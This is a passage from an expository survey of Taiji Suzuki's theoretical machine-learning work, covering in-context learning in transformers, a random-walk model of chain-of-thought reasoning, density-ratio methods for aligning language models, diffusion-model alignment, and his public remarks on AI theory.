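ŷ = (1/n) · Σ y_i · h(x_i)ᵀ W h(x),

where W is a trained matrix. This is a weighted sum of the example outputs, and the weights depend on how the examples' features match those of the new input.

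Suppose each task is to predict house prices in a different city. Prices everywhere depend on the same few features of a house, but how much each feature matters varies by city. The model has to learn the features in pretraining, and then learns from the examples in the prompt how much each one matters in that city.

Kim and Suzuki let the number of neurons and the prompt length go to infinity. They also assume that the attention layer trains much faster than the features, so that W is always optimal for the current features. The loss then depends only on the distribution of neurons. The attention layer makes this loss nonconvex, so the argument for mean-field Langevin dynamics does not apply.

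They proved that the loss still has no misleading local minima. Any point where training could stall before finding the right features is a saddle point, where the loss still decreases in some direction. At a global minimum, the network has learned the true features up to an invertible linear transformation, which W can undo. On any new task, the model then does as well as the best weighted sum of those features, so it solves every task that is itself such a sum.

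Gradient descent almost always avoids saddles in ordinary finite-dimensional problems, and Kim and Suzuki extended this result to distributions of neurons. They admit that "almost always" is hard to make rigorous for distributions, because the space of distributions has no standard measure of volume.

They also proved a bound on training time for a modified procedure that occasionally replaces a small fraction of the neurons with random new ones. Once the loss is below a certain threshold, it falls to ε in a time proportional to k²/ε, regardless of the number of inputs. They have no such bound for the whole of training, which may pass close to several saddles and slow down at each. They conjectured that random perturbations would solve this problem, and Suzuki studied escape from saddles again in a 2025 paper with Naoya Yamamoto and Kim.

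Kim and Suzuki tested a toy transformer with 20 inputs, five features and 500 neurons, and pretrained it on 10,000 prompts of 1,000 examples each. Training W and the features together produced nearly the same learning curve as keeping W at its best value, so the assumption about speeds seems harmless in this case. Replacing and perturbing neurons helped considerably when some of the true features were redundant. The model also improved sharply on a task the theory does not cover, predicting the length of the feature vector.

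Language models normally use softmax attention, which turns similarity scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Kim and Suzuki justify their linear version by arguing that it reproduces several aspects of softmax attention and is much easier to analyse. They also point out that in many papers, earlier researchers constructed weights by hand to show that a transformer could learn in context, and that trained models may not work that way. Their own theory covers training, but only for one attention layer and infinitely long numerical prompts.

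In *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2026), Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan also emphasize feed-forward layers, which they find let transformers represent nonlinear features in context. A single block can represent only a limited range of these features, but a deep transformer overcomes this limit by dividing the computation among many blocks. A one-block theory may therefore miss much of what real models can do.

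### Finding a new feature in each prompt

In Kim and Suzuki's model, the features are the same in every task, so the transformer has already learned them before it receives a prompt. *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning* (Nishikawa, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Suzuki co-authored, studies tasks in which the relevant feature changes. Each prompt is a single-index problem with its own direction β, which the model has to find from the examples in the prompt. All the directions lie in an r-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, and r may be much smaller than d.

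The model has one softmax attention layer followed by a two-layer network. Pretraining takes one gradient step on the attention matrix, which finds the r-dimensional subspace, and then fits the output weights by ridge regression. This resembles the procedure of Ba and colleagues.

The softmax then helps to find β within it. It weights each example by an exponential whose exponent, in this model, includes the label y. The exponential of y contains y², y³ and higher powers, so the attention layer transforms the labels automatically. This solves the problem with y = z³ − 3z, where y is uncorrelated with z but y³ is not. The attention output is approximately a constant plus a multiple of β·x, or of (β·x)² if g is even. The final network turns this into a prediction of g(β·x).

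For a polynomial g, a kernel method applied to the prompt needs a number of examples that grows as a power of d, and the power rises with the degree of g. An earlier result by Kazusato Oko, Suzuki and others replaced d with r, but the power still rose with the degree. Nishikawa and colleagues proved that a fixed power of r is enough, whatever the degree. The number of tasks needed for pretraining still grows as a power of d.

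They also trained a six-layer version of GPT-2, an early language model design, on the cubic z³ − 3z. The number of examples it needed in the prompt grew roughly as d^1.15, so doubling the number of inputs, d, multiplied the required examples by about 2.2. The theoretical limits imply a factor of 8 for kernel methods and about 2.8 for methods that use only correlations with the untransformed label. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a real language model because its architecture is realistic, although the training data are still synthetic numbers.

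Nishikawa and colleagues present single-index targets as a statistical testbed for feature learning, and they write in their lay summary that their guarantees explain how the ability emerges from gradient-based training. But in the proof they fix many entries of the attention matrices at zero. Kuwataka and Suzuki (2025) use the same simplification in *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* and note that it is common in theoretical work on transformers.

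Kuwataka and Suzuki also identify two limits of the earlier result. The attention output contains unwanted higher powers of β·x, which cause an error that does not vanish for fixed d, however long the prompt is. The model also cannot easily adapt if g changes between prompts. They address both problems with test-time training, which briefly updates some of the weights on the examples in each prompt. The error then approaches the noise level as the prompt and the network grow, even if g changes. However, the method lacks the defining property of in-context learning, which is that the weights stay fixed.

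*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (October 2026) compares two ways of arranging a transformer for these tasks. The first applies fixed nonlinear features and then linear attention. Kim and Suzuki use the same order, but their features are learned. The second applies attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinear function, as Nishikawa and colleagues do. The second design succeeds once the number of examples in the prompt is proportional to d, and it can then use all the polynomial components of the target at once. This linear growth in the number of examples is close to what Nishikawa and colleagues measured in GPT-2.

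## Reasoning, alignment and public statements on AI

In the in-context learning results, the model produces its answer in one pass through the network. Many current language models first write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which Suzuki co-wrote, models this process mathematically to explain why search, reinforcement learning and distillation can all improve reasoning.

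### Reasoning as a walk between clusters

The model is a random walk in which each position is a statement, such as a sentence or an equation, and each move is a reasoning step. Easy steps, such as rearranging an equation, stay within a cluster of statements that have roughly the same meaning. Hard steps, such as applying the right theorem, lead from one cluster to another and occur only with a small probability ε. The task is to get from a given start to a given end, for instance from a problem to the last line of its proof.

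Suppose there are K clusters of M statements each. The walk moves freely within a cluster, so it spends only about 1/M of its time at a statement with a way out. From there it leaves with probability ε, so escaping takes about M/ε steps. Kim and colleagues assume that a typical problem needs a number of hard steps proportional to K, so the total is about KM/ε. With 10 clusters of 100 statements and ε at one in a million, that is a billion steps, nearly all of them within clusters.

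Making hard steps more likely would help, but raising the probability of every rare step would not, because many rare steps stay inside a cluster. The search algorithm therefore has to identify the hard steps. It starts several walks from one random statement and runs them long enough to map the cluster. Each walk then continues until it lands outside the mapped area, and the algorithm records that last step as hard. After about K log K rounds, it has very probably found all the hard steps. The whole search takes about as long as solving a single problem without it, and it needs no external feedback on which steps are good.

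A developer can keep the resulting list as an external guide or use it to retrain the model. Kim and colleagues prove that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the probability of hard steps to a ceiling of order 1/(M(log M)⁴) and leaves the model's other behaviour almost unchanged. For M = 100, and with constants set to 1, the ceiling is about one in 45,000, so the billion steps fall to about 45 million. In this model, reinforcement learning only makes the walk more likely to take hard steps that were already possible after pretraining.

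Distillation trains a small model on the chains of thought of a larger one. The small model keeps one representative statement per cluster and learns only which clusters lead to which. In the example, its table of transition probabilities has 10 × 10 entries instead of 1,000 × 1,000. The small model finds a route through the clusters in a number of steps proportional to K, however small ε is, and the original model can then fill in the easy steps. The proof also assumes that all hard steps into a cluster arrive at the same statement.

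Kim and colleagues also prove a negative result in the paper. They attach an operation to each hard step, such as switching an answer between true and false, and ask for the outcome at the end of the path. A learner can work this out only if it knows which steps were hard. The task is easy with a map of all the clusters, but a gradient-based learner that sees only the path and its immediate surroundings cannot do noticeably better than guessing in a reasonable number of training steps. This is because a rare step inside a cluster looks just like one that leaves it when only the nearby steps are visible.

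Kim and colleagues call this a toy model, and the paper is purely theoretical. Its pretrained model is a table of probabilities rather than a transformer, and each step depends only on the current statement. A bigger limitation is that every step the model can take is valid. Real language models also take wrong steps, so a search that rewards rare steps could reward rare mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest studying searches guided by outcome rewards, which depend on the final result.

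### Aligning language models with density ratios

Two other papers from 2025 concern alignment, the training of a model so that its outputs match human preferences or intentions. Of the 142 publications listed under *Suzuki, Taiji* in ML Anthology, only these two mention alignment in their titles.

The standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with people comparing pairs of responses. A reward model learns to give each response a score r, on the assumption that

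P(a beats b) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, omits the separate reward model but keeps the same assumption.

In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) point out that some preferences cannot fit the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that three equal groups of people rank three responses as abc, bca and cab. Two thirds of people then prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. To match these preferences, the model would have to score a above b, b above c, and c above a, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three responses the same score and therefore predicts 50 per cent for every pair, however much data it gets.

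A method is statistically consistent if its result converges to the truth as the data grow. Higuchi and Suzuki seek this property without assuming any formula for preferences. Their method, DDRO, uses single responses that annotators have marked as good or bad. Write p⁺ for the distribution of the good responses, p⁻ for that of the bad ones and p_ref for the output of the original model. If annotators approve a fraction t of that output, then

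p_ref = t·p⁺ + (1 − t)·p⁻.

The goal is a language model whose output distribution is p⁺. Suppose t is one half and the original model gives one response 10 per cent of the time. If that response makes up 16 per cent of good responses, it must make up 4 per cent of bad responses, so the ratio p⁻/p⁺ is 1/4. Any probability that the new model assigns to the response implies a value for this ratio. At 10 per cent the implied ratio is 1, and training should raise the probability to 16 per cent, where the implied ratio is the correct 1/4. The training loss consists of averages over the two samples, as in Suzuki's early density-ratio work.

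DDRO avoids the difficulty by learning which responses people approve of instead of which they prefer in a pair, so it does not reproduce the cycle in the example. But it makes its own assumption that t is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely to be exactly true because a model usually answers easy questions better than hard ones.

Higuchi and Suzuki prove that if the model can represent p⁺, the squared error in the probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample. The bound also contains the factor 1/m², where m is the probability of the least likely good response. A response of 100 words, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 10^(−30), which makes the factor at least 10^60. The theorem therefore describes the error as n goes to infinity but gives almost no information about it for datasets of realistic size.

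The experiments also used a different loss from the one in the theorem. Training with the original loss caused spikes in the gradient, so Higuchi and Suzuki passed each term through a function that damps large values. In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues note that the consistency guarantee no longer holds for this altered loss.

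Higuchi and Suzuki tested DDRO on four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. DDRO roughly matched or beat KTO, another method that learns from single labelled responses, on most benchmarks. The exception was AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges the responses. KTO won 66 to 74 per cent of its comparisons there, and DDRO won 53 to 60 per cent. This gap of about 14 points is large, though Higuchi and Suzuki describe KTO as slightly ahead, and AlpacaEval is the benchmark closest to measuring preferences. On a different dataset, DDRO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval with all four models, even though it did not use the information about which responses were paired.

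Takahashi and colleagues fixed the problem in the theory by estimating p⁺/p_ref instead. This ratio can never exceed 1/t, so no single example can dominate the training loss, and the factor 1/m² disappears from the bound. The idea of a bounded ratio comes from earlier work that Suzuki co-wrote. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the dataset from the KTO comparison, the new method had an AlpacaEval win rate of 17.3 per cent, against 15.7 for DDRO and 9.3 for KTO. On a second dataset it matched DDRO. The ranking of DDRO and KTO is the reverse of the earlier one, so it seems to depend on the base model and the test set-up.

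### Why fitting preferences does not show safety

Higuchi and Suzuki present consistency as important for safe deployment. Consistency removes one source of error, a wrong formula for preferences, but a consistent method can still produce an unsafe model.

The target p⁺ is whatever the annotators approve. Takahashi and colleagues write that "true human preference" in this sense "does not mean a universal preference shared by all humans". GPT-3.5-turbo, rather than a human, labelled the dataset that both papers used. If annotators approve a persuasive falsehood or overlook a flaw in computer code, that error becomes part of the target, and more data only makes the model reproduce it more faithfully.

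The error measure is also a poor guide to harm, because it counts only responses that annotators approve. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 good responses, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent under p⁺, and a model gives each of them 0.09 per cent and the remaining 10 per cent to a harmful response that nobody approved. The probability of each good response is off by 0.0001, so the squared error is 10^(−8), yet one answer in ten is harmful. The harmful response disappears only when the error is exactly zero, which no finite dataset guarantees.

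The theorem also averages over prompts like those in the training data, so it gives little assurance about rare prompts or prompts designed to cause harm. The experiments covered reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and preference, but not whether the models refuse dangerous requests.

### Aligning diffusion models

*Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko and colleagues, 2025), which Suzuki co-authored, addresses a difficulty in aligning diffusion models. These models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The probability that a model generates a given image is hard to compute, but standard alignment objectives such as DPO's depend on it.

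Their method learns a weight for each image, so that an image with twice the weight should appear twice as often as before. In each round, a neural network updates the weights in the direction that improves the objective, averaged with the directions from earlier rounds. Learning the weights requires only samples from the pretrained model. Then, a correction at each denoising step steers the unfinished image towards finished images with high weights.

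Mean-field Langevin dynamics would be very slow here because images fall into many separate groups, and small random kicks rarely move a sample from one group to another. The pretrained model already reaches all the groups, so Kawata and colleagues use it to generate the samples. For a convex objective, they prove that doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound on the remaining gap to the optimum, apart from the neural network's errors. For non-convex objectives, they prove only that the updates settle down, possibly at a suboptimal solution. Another theorem bounds the error that the denoising steps add.

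Unlike DDRO, this method takes the alignment objective as given. If the objective is DPO's, the Bradley–Terry assumption remains. The guarantee covers only the optimization of the objective, not its quality.

The experiments were small. In the first, the data formed two clouds of points, and the preferred points were those closest to the centre of one cloud. The method cut the average distance from that centre from 3.26 to 2.02, while Diffusion-DPO, an existing method, reached 3.01 at best. Kawata and colleagues also got a butterfly-image model to produce lighter butterflies and a head-CT model to produce upright scans. "Alignment" here means moving a model's output towards any chosen property, whether or not it relates to human values.

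### Public statements

Suzuki's public comments on AI are mostly about why the field needs theory. In *Young Faculty*, a University of Tokyo profile dated 5 October 2018, he says that a great need for data analysis lies behind the "hype" about artificial intelligence. He calls overfitting one of the biggest problems in the practical use of machine learning and says that the reasons for deep learning's success are not well understood. As a sign of the field's popularity, he mentions that tickets for that year's NIPS conference sold out in 11 minutes and 38 seconds. He argues that basic research is still important and expects it to lead to a new principle of intelligent information processing.

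In the lecture slides of 18 June 2023, Suzuki describes a flood of competing hypotheses about which methods work well. As an example of academic concern, he cites Ali Rahimi's criticism that deep learning is "alchemy", which Rahimi made at NIPS in 2017 while accepting an award for a paper on kernel methods. For the private sector, he lists a reluctance to use systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect, and companies' duty to explain what they do. Suzuki attributes these concerns to others and presents theory as a response to them.

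In 2024 slides for prospective graduate students, Suzuki says more directly that theory should remedy a situation in which everyone uses a method no one understands. He wants theory to support accountability, clarify what deep learning can and cannot do, and guide the design of new methods. He also compares the role of mathematics in machine learning to its role in physics, where relativity drew on Riemannian geometry and quantum mechanics on functional analysis.

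No statement by Suzuki on catastrophic risk from AI, AI timelines or regulation was found in these sources, and his technical papers do not reveal a view on these subjects. The closest remark is in the introduction to the DDRO paper, where he and Higuchi write that language models can produce harmful information, biased opinions and misinformation, with potential risks to society.
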